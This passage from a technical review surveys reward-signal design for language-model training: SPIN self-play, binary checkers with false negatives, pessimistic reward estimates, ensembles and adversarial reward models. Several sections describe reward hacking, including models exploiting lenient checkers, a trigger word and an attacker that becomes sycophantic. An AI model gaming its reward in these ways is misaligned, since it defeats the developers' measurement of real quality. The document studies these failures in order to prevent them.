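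Separating preference from labeling propensity requires outside information or an extra assumption. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the easiest case, where the designer knows the propensity and can divide the labeling rate by it. When the propensity is unknown, the two can still be separated if every combination of the features that affect labeling includes some examples that are certain to be positive. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues show in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) that the data can also determine both functions if each is a logistic curve and their parameters differ. Swapping the two curves leaves their product unchanged, so the designer also needs a way to tell which one is preference.

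*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes that, within a topic, whether users respond is unrelated to whether the answer was good. It then weights each topic's approval rate by the topic's share of all conversations. If coding accounts for half of the conversations but 80% of the ratings, and users approve of 60% of coding answers and 90% of the others, the raw approval rate is 66% and the corrected rate is 75%. This weighting doesn't help if dissatisfied users respond more often within each topic.

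Another option is to find something that affects whether users respond but not how they feel about the answer. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) lists such auxiliary variables among the usual ways to recover ratings when their values affect whether they are missing. A chatbot company could create one by making the copy button more prominent for randomly chosen users. It could also ask a random sample of users for a rating, though some would ignore the request.

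### Evidence from what users do next

A user who never rates an answer may still complain about it in the next message, which is better evidence than a missing rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model the user's reply and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the original answer. If someone asks for only "yes" or "no" and then complains about a longer answer, the extra words become less likely once the model sees the complaint, so training discourages them.

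Results for this kind of feedback are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two large collections of real conversations. Training on what users wanted, as well as whether they were satisfied, improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on real conversations matched or beat conventional ones. Its method checks refusals separately because users also complain when a model correctly refuses a request, and this check improved the results.

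*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to track where they looked while reading answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. Such data could help distinguish a user who read an answer closely from one who never looked at it, but ordinary users would have to agree to let a chatbot watch them through their webcams.

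## Counting unconfirmed answers as wrong in language-model training

Two common practices in language-model training count the model's answers as bad unless they are shown to be good. In one, the model's answer always loses a comparison with a human-written answer. In the other, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to answers it can confirm and 0 to all others.

### The model's own answer as the loser

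Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to make human-written answers more likely. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, found that repeating this on the same answers soon stopped helping, even though the model's own answers were still worse. Their method, SPIN, improves the model further with the same data by using the model's answers as negative examples.

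1. Take a question x with a human-written answer y.
2. Let the current model, pₜ, write its own answer y′.
3. Train a new model p to make y more likely and y′ less likely than they were under pₜ.
4. Let the new model write fresh answers, and repeat.

The loss for each pair is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-z}\big), \qquad z = \lambda \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}$$

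This is the Bradley–Terry loss, where an answer's reward is λ times the change in its log-probability, but nobody compares y with y′. At the start of a round, p equals pₜ, so z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With λ = 0.1, raising the log-probability of y by 10 and lowering that of y′ by 10 raises z to 2 and cuts the loss to 0.13.

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 questions. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1 point combined. Chen and colleagues call the preferred answers human-written, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with OpenAI's models. The rejected answers therefore probably came from a weaker model than the preferred ones, which suits the default of scoring unconfirmed answers low.

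### When the model catches up

If training solved a round of SPIN perfectly, the new model would be

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where p_data is the distribution of human answers. What matters is how often people give an answer compared with the model, not how good the answer is. With λ = 1, a single perfect round would copy the human distribution exactly, and a correct answer that no person wrote would end up with a probability of 0. Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only when the model matches the human data, and they acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on its performance.

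In practice, SPIN can get worse before it settles. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran it for five rounds from the same starting model and tested it on ten tasks. The average score rose from 38.6 to 41.1 by the third round, then fell to 40.6 by the fifth. They point out that when y′ is identical to y, z is 0 for any model, so the loss no longer favors one model over another. When the answers differ but are equally good, each comparison still trains the model against one of them. These effects cancel on average once the model matches the human data, but may not cancel in a limited sample.

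T-SPIN, a variant of SPIN, adds a comparison between the model's current answer and one it wrote before self-play began, and treats the old answer as worse. This comparison stays informative after the model has caught up with the human text. T-SPIN also drops pₜ from the loss. It improved in every round and finished at 43.5, compared with 41.8 without the extra comparison. *SPACE* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for SPIN and two related methods, and uses a different loss, noise-contrastive estimation, to stabilize training.

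Neither remedy identifies which of the model's answers are good. With spreadsheet formulas, a program can check this by running them. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) runs each generated formula and compares its result with that of the reference formula. If the reference is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, the results match, but plain SPIN still lowers the probability of the model's formula.

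Xie's counts show how common such false negatives are. In the first round, 71.4% of the model's formulas were identical to the reference and 83.9% gave the right result, so about 44% of the formulas that differed from the reference were correct. By the fourth round this share had risen to 51%, much as GAIL's false negatives increase when its agent improves.

Xie gave wrong formulas full weight as negatives and tried several weights for correct formulas that differed from the reference.

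| Weight of correct formulas as negatives | Identical to reference | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Full weight (plain SPIN) | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| None | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Adaptive, at most 25% | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Removing the false negatives raised the share of correct results by 4.5 points over plain SPIN. The adaptive weight mainly brought the model's style closer to the reference. Its advantage over a fixed weight of 10% is hard to explain, because the paper's counts imply that the adaptive weight would have stayed at about 13% to 14% throughout.

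Matching the reference more closely doesn't always make an answer better. Xie inspected 500 reference formulas and judged that about 18% could be shorter or more idiomatic. In some of these cases the model had written a better formula than the reference, and plain SPIN would have trained the model not to write it.

### Learning one person's style

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, make the same assumption with fewer than ten examples, all from one person. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on the examples and then repeatedly samples new answers from it. It ranks the person's examples first, then the latest model's answers, then those of earlier versions from newest to oldest. In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons are between the examples and the latest answers, 20% are between the examples and older answers, and 10%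 are between newer and older answers. The ranking resembles the one in D-REX, with earlier stages of training in place of higher levels of noise.

Counting unconfirmed answers as wrong is easier to defend here, because a general-purpose model seldom writes the way a particular person does. The 16 participants in one study often rewrote nearly half of GPT-4's draft emails to produce their examples. DITTO's emails then won 69% of blind comparisons, while those from ordinary fine-tuning won 56%.

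Every comparison between the person and the model favors the person, yet the trained model can in principle do better than the examples. Shaikh and colleagues show that it does whenever

$$J^* - \bar r_E \;>\; \alpha\big(D(\hat\pi,\pi^*) - D(\hat\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here r̄_E is the average reward of the examples, and J* is the highest average reward a model can reach after subtracting a penalty, weighted by α, for differing from the starting model π_ref. D measures how much the trained model π̂ differs from another model, and π* is the model that reaches J*. The condition is easiest to meet when the examples leave room for improvement and training ends close to π*. The main benchmark can't show whether this happened, because GPT-4 judged only which text sounded more like the author.

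DITTO needs some protection against overfitting. Changing the reference model after every round, as SPIN does, cut DITTO's win rate from 70% to 46%, and performance declined after more than six rounds.

### Zero for whatever the checker can't confirm

For math and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a stored reference or runs the code against tests. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. This scoring assumes that unconfirmed answers are wrong, though no person has judged them to be bad. A correct answer gets 0 if the model writes 0.5 and the checker recognizes only 1/2, or if the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

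GRPO, the algorithm from the ImplicitRM experiments, converts the rewards of a group of answers to the same question into weights:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers and four are correct, but the checker confirms only two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

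| Answers | Weight with correct labels | Weight with the checker's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct and confirmed | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct but unconfirmed | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

Training lowers the probability of the two unconfirmed answers as strongly as that of the wrong ones. The total weight on the four correct answers is still positive, at about +2.3, compared with +4 under correct labels. So if the checker misses correct answers at random, the model still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. If the checker always misses the same kind of answer, such as one written in words, the model learns to avoid that kind.

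When the checker confirms none of the eight answers, all the weights are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If all eight answers are correct, correct labels would also give every answer a weight of 0. But if the checker confirms only six of them, those six get weights of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, so everything the model learns from the question comes from the checker's mistakes.

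### How often checkers reject correct answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 math answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives the figure as a share of all answers rather than rejected ones.) The most common causes of these wrong rejections were wording, formatting and notation.

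During training on difficult questions, about 20% of the answers at each step were false negatives, meaning correct answers that the checker marked wrong. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer to 50% of the questions, while the language models used as judges found none to 35%. The false negatives therefore removed the learning signal from about 15% of the questions.

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks answers the rule-based checker has rejected. It added 6% to the cost of training and raised the average score on four math benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another. Most of this gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from questions with hard-to-check answers. The two models' scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points on that benchmark, but by an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 on the other three. The gains on those three may be understated,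 because the rule-based checker also graded them and could have rejected correct answers. But the training questions were chosen because they produced false negatives, so training on a typical set would probably yield a smaller gain.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such errors. On average, rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct math answers, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Settings also matter, since four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

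The error rate also varies with the difficulty of the problem. One checker that works without a reference answer rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Elkan and Noto's ranking result assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be labeled, but here the answers to hard problems, which a model most needs to learn from, are the least likely to get a label.

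A developer can correct for the checker's errors statistically, without rechecking every rejected answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of rejected answers to a small model to estimate the false-negative rate, then adjusts the training updates. With real checkers, training with these corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than training with the uncorrected reward.

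Developers can also avoid questions that are hard to check. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, rewrote its math questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new answer was a + b + c. This makes checking easy but narrows what the model practices. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on questions with simple answers scored 53% on the hard-to-check benchmark, while one trained on harder-to-check questions with TinyV scored 69%.

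### Answers cut off by a length limit

An answer that reaches the length limit usually has no final result to check, so it counts as a failure. The model may have been reasoning well and needed more space, or it may have been repeating itself.

The DAPO team first removed truncated answers from the training loss, so that they counted as neither good nor bad. The score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 30% to 36% on the 2024 problems. Another change to the algorithm brought it to 38%, and it rose to 41% when the team added a gradual penalty for length. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) and grows linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. This penalty is an explicit preference for shorter answers, whereas the default counts truncated answers as wrong.

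These gains were measured by adding the changes one at a time in a fixed order, and the competition has only 30 problems, so six points is about two problems. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving out truncated answers helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. A likely reason is that a short limit cuts off many sound answers, while most answers that exceed a long limit have gone wrong.

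### Which error costs more?

A more lenient checker rejects fewer correct answers, but it may accept more wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this trade-off for random errors. If FN is the share of correct answers the checker rejects and FP is the share of wrong answers it accepts, a correct answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong one's by

$$J = (1 - \text{FN}) - \text{FP}$$

When J is positive, errors mainly slow learning. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 the model learns to prefer wrong answers. In the eight-answer example, J is 0.5. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for three real checkers, which give the following values of J.

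| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on the MATH-500 benchmark | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath reward model, on other data | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Slower learning still lowers the final score if the training budget runs out. In programming experiments with J = 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Other evidence is less clear. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models with 25 combinations of random false-positive and false-negative rates. In ten pairs of runs, the two rates were swapped. The run with more false negatives reached a higher peak in six pairs and a lower one in three, with one tie. All the runs used the same random seed, and the paper warns against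 inferring from them that one type of error is generally preferable.

Tolerance for random errors also depends on the model. A Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

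False positives become much more dangerous when they follow a pattern. Within a single group, GRPO weights false positives and false negatives equally strongly. In a group of eight, a lone accepted answer gets a weight of +2.65, right or wrong, and a lone rejected answer gets −2.65. As training continues, a rejected form becomes rarer, and the model can often switch to one that passes. In one experiment, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. But a wrong answer that passes becomes more common, so it earns more reward and can crowd out all other answers.

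In experiments the review describes, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python." The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Persistent false positives are common in real programming tests. According to an audit cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined accept at least one wrong solution. Training on such tests raised the measured reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, so the model did not learn to exploit the flawed tests.

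This is a good reason to keep a strict checker when a lenient one would be easy to fool, but when a checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain, the model's accuracy stopped improving. A second check like TinyV's recovers some of those answers but can also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how many TinyV lets through.

Some checkers can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For these, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training only on rejected answers and treating those that pass as unlabeled, which reverses the usual assumption. This avoids rewarding wrong answers that pass, but rejected answers don't indicate which of the remaining answers the model should make more likely.

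## Lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain

Unlike a checker, which gives 0 to every answer it can't confirm, a learned reward model scores some unfamiliar answers too high, and training steers the policy toward them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by lowering each predicted reward according to how uncertain it is. Further ratings can then raise the reward again.

### Why training finds the overestimates

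In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers to a question, say 16, and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. That answer may be the best one, or it may be a mediocre one whose reward the model greatly overestimated. Zero labels in offline learning avoid this problem because they can underestimate the reward but not overestimate it.

Reinforcement learning worsens the problem because it makes high-scoring answers more common, which moves the policy away from the kinds of answers people rated. Predicted reward can then keep rising while real quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization or reward hacking.

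Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that human ratings do little to determine how a reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. They trained 25 reward models on the same human comparisons, changing only the random seeds. On new comparisons of summaries, the largest models were all about 71% accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But models with different seeds in pretraining (the initial training on general text) disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on.

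*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that an overestimate can also hurt good answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. If three sound answers score 0.7 and a strange one scores 0.9, the average is 0.75. The strange answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each sound one gets −0.58, so training makes the sound answers less likely.

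### A penalty that shrinks as ratings arrive

A low score for unfamiliar answers removes the incentive to seek them out. One way to set it is the lower confidence bound:

$$r_{\text{low}} = \text{mean} - k\,\sigma$$

The mean and the standard deviation σ come from an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The basic form of PDS, the offline method with ten reward models, works the same way. An optimistic learner would add kσ instead of subtracting it, to encourage the agent to try what it doesn't know.

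Suppose the ensemble gives a familiar answer a mean of 0.7 with a deviation of 0.05, and a strange answer a mean of 0.9 with a deviation of 0.3. People then rate several answers like the strange one as good, which cuts its deviation to 0.1.

| Rule | Familiar answer | Strange answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.70 | 0.90 | Strange |
| Lower bound, k = 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Familiar |
| Minimum label for anything unrated | 0.70 | 0 | Familiar |
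| Lower bound after the new ratings | 0.65 | 0.80 | Strange |
| Minimum label after the new ratings | 0.70 | 0 | Familiar |

The flat minimum ignores evidence from similar answers, so the strange answer stays at 0 until someone rates that exact answer. The lower bound uses this evidence, but which answer ranks highest depends on k. Before the new ratings, the strange answer would have ranked highest for any k below 0.8.

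Some researchers subtract the variance instead, or simply use the lowest prediction in the ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the possible rewards for an answer. The formula gives their mean when β is very large and the worst case when β is close to 0. In between, if the possible rewards follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus σ²/(2β). Squaring the standard deviation increases the relative penalty on unfamiliar answers. In the example, the strange answer's initial penalty is 36 times the familiar one's, compared with 6 times under the lower bound.

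All these rules need a measure of uncertainty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies a lower bound to best-of-n sampling, explains that the corrected score should never exceed the true reward but should come close to it for good answers, or the rule would reject them too.

### The theory of pessimistic preference learning

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that a policy trained on pessimistic reward estimates can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward model fails. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, θᵀφ, and that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.

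Their method first fits the weights θ̂ to the comparisons. It then considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the data and picks the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, it maximizes

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\varphi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\varphi_\pi - v)\big\rVert$$

Here φ̄_π is the average of the features in the answers that policy π gives, and v is a reference point. The matrix Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each feature. The factor f shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The expression is a lower confidence bound for a whole policy.

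The penalty matters because one lucky comparison can mislead the policy. Suppose the reward of answer Y is well known, and answer X, which is worth one point less, has been compared only once, with Y. X has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting model gives X the highest reward allowed, because nothing in the data contradicts that. The policy then picks X and loses a point. The average loss is therefore 0.27 points, and even a million comparisons of other answers would not reduce it. Under the pessimistic rule, X's reward is so uncertain after one comparison that the policy picks Y.

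Zhu and colleagues prove a formal version of this result. In a problem with four possible actions, the policy based on the best-fitting model loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

The guarantee has a coverage condition. With d features and n comparisons, and leaving out constants, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy π* by at most

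$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\varphi_{\pi^*} - v)\big\rVert$$

The second factor is small only if people compared answers that differ in the ways the best policy's answers differ from the reference answers. Suppose the best answers include a worked example and the reference answers don't. If every compared pair differs in this feature, the factor is 1. If only 1% of pairs do, it is 10, and getting the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons. The comparisons don't have to include every kind of bad answer. If the data don't cover the best policy, the bound still holds relative to any policy they do cover.

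The reference point v is necessary because comparisons don't fix a zero point. If every answer shares some feature, no comparison reveals how much that feature is worth, so without a reference the uncertainty about every answer's reward is unbounded. Ensembles have a similar problem. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, while another scores them 12 and 11. Both models prefer the first answer by one point, but the standard deviation of their scores is 5 for each answer, and the first model always gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

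The theory assumes fixed features and a linear reward, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. They suggest approximations, including the pessimistic offline algorithms CQL and ATAC, and a penalty that most language-model developers already used.

### Staying close to the starting policy

That penalty keeps the new policy π near the starting policy π₀. It changes the reward for an answer y to a question x into

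$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely gets a penalty of 0.69. The average penalty over the policy's answers is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy acts as a low default reward for anything that policy would rarely write. Suppose the starting policy gives a familiar answer 99% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time, and the reward model predicts 0.7 for the familiar answer and 0.9 for the strange one. If β is the weight on the penalty, the optimal policy gives the strange answer about 7% of the time when β = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 0.02. So if 0.9 is an overestimate, a weak penalty only slows the policy's shift toward the strange answer.

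Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for this penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy within what the data cover. But the penalty measures distance from the starting policy rather than from the rated answers, and these can differ when another model wrote the rated answers. It also doesn't shrink as people rate more answers. If people rated thousands of answers of a new kind and liked them all, the predicted reward might rise, but the penalty for writing such answers would stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy should move away from its starting point when there is good evidence for doing so.

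### Ensembles, and the errors their members share

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained five much smaller reward models on its choices. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

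In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, using an ensemble raised final quality by about 30% over a single reward model, or 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance from the average prevented it. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance significantly.

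Eisenstein's experiments with human comparisons were less encouraging. Subtracting the standard deviation was seldom better than just averaging the ensemble's rewards. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. When an evaluator model compared the starting policy's summaries with the best of many, as picked by the reward models, the picked summaries won 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't.

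The ensembles also failed when all their reward models had learned to reward the same feature, which no rule for combining scores could fix. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were in list format, up from about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the source text. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers.

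If all five models give a strange answer a reward of 0.9, the deviation is 0 and the lower bound is also 0.9. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A flat minimum label, or a filter like Xu and Denil's that sets the reward to 0 outside familiar states, could penalize such an answer because it doesn't depend on disagreement. However, it would also penalize good unfamiliar answers.

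Later research has looked for better measures of uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates it from a single reward model, so it doesn't need an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares models that predict an upper and a lower bound for each reward, and tests both whether the bounds are accurate and whether the model picks the better answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses held-out data to adjust the width of its bounds. Such adjustments usually assume that new answers resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as training changes the policy's answers.

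*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers rewards where human preferences are uncertain. More labels can't remove this kind of uncertainty. If half of raters like blunt answers and half dislike them, another thousand ratings will just show the same split.

### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

Before policy training, developers can find answers that the reward model overestimates and train it to score them low, instead of penalizing uncertain answers during policy training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Adv-RM in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*.

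1. Take two reward models and choose one as the target.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a language model that writes answers the target scores above average and the other model scores as low as possible.
3. Keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and record the ordinary one as preferred.
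5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

No person judges the attacker's answers. Bukharin and colleagues argue that answers unlike those in the training data are probably poor. This again treats unlabeled behavior as bad by default, but they apply the assumption only where a second model's score supports it.

The attacks exposed errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, respectively. So for the last two models, people didn't confirm the automatic label in about a fifth of pairs, although some of those may have been ties.

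The team also measured when disagreement indicates low quality. In a simulated setting with a known true reward, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the true reward among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Penalizing every small disagreement would therefore mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary answers, which may be why Eisenstein's cautious rules seldom beat the average.

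After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the simulated setting, they reached only slightly higher peak quality, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later and less severely. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 attack examples made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The method can't find an answer that both reward models overrate.

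Other researchers have tested variations on this approach. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to corrupt correct reasoning steps and another to detect the errors. Both models' rewards depend partly on whether the altered step is actually wrong, so a harmless change need not count as an error. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), an AI judge preferred policies trained with adversarially trained reward models, and those policies stayed closer to their starting point. More intense adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference.

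In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to recognize exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. An attacker that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic without any reward for flattery. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploitation in others.

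*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other over repeated rounds, without outside evidence, can come to rely on the same shortcuts. Adv-RM's labels come from reward models, so it still needs human judgments to show whether the new scores are right.

### Lava and gold

An overestimated reward may lead a chatbot to write a page of needless lists, but it can lead a robot to cause irreversible damage. This risk is the main safety argument for treating the unknown as possibly bad. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a robot whose designer writes a reward function for reaching a target, with a preference for dirt paths over grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't score it sensibly, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive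 straight through the lava.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes she chose weights w̃ that lead to good behavior in the environments she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\varphi\big)$$

Here w* is the true set of weights, φ̃ counts the features the robot encounters in those environments when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Those environments contain no lava, so its count in φ̃ is 0 and its true weight has no effect on the probability. The written reward therefore provides evidence about the true weights of grass and dirt but not lava.

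The robot then samples many possible sets of weights and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward. Suppose each step on lava might be worth −5, 0 or +5. A robot that used the average, 0, would take a shortcut across the lava, but one that plans for the worst case, −5, goes around it.

In simulated grid worlds where 5% of the terrain was lava, robots using this method entered it less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method still helped when the robot had no lava sensor, only raw measurements. It worked less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labeled every square as grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behavior based on those labels, which made it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain.

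The result also depends on which reference point is worth 0 under every possible reward. If it is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the average features from the training environment worked best in these tests, and made the robot fall back on the kind of behavior the designer had already seen.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava because nobody mentioned it will also avoid "a giant pot of gold." The designer's reward provides no evidence about either, so the worst case is equally bad for both. They say the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. One answer about gold would remove the reason to avoid it, but their experiments don't include such questions.

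### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the argument to an idealized agent in almost any environment. The agent starts with many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models and chooses the policy with the highest score.

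The agent also lets a mentor, such as a person, choose an action when following the mentor looks sufficiently better than following its own cautious plan, or when that plan has a worst-case value of 0.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause a given type of event that has never happened. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts the minimum reward, 0, forever. Until the event happens, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no observation can count against it relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance or even know that it is dangerous.

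The proof applies equally to good events, so such an agent might do very little. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They first respond by proving that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to 0. The agent therefore can't stay idle forever if idleness earns less reward than the mentor's behavior.

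They also show that the agent can do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For complex tasks, they argue only informally that an agent that is 99% pessimistic can still exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and they expect that people overlook such patterns "very often."

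An agent modeled on imitation would be about as cautious, so much of the case for pessimism rests on this last argument. It is hard to combine with the safety guarantee, which limits the probability of causing the event to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

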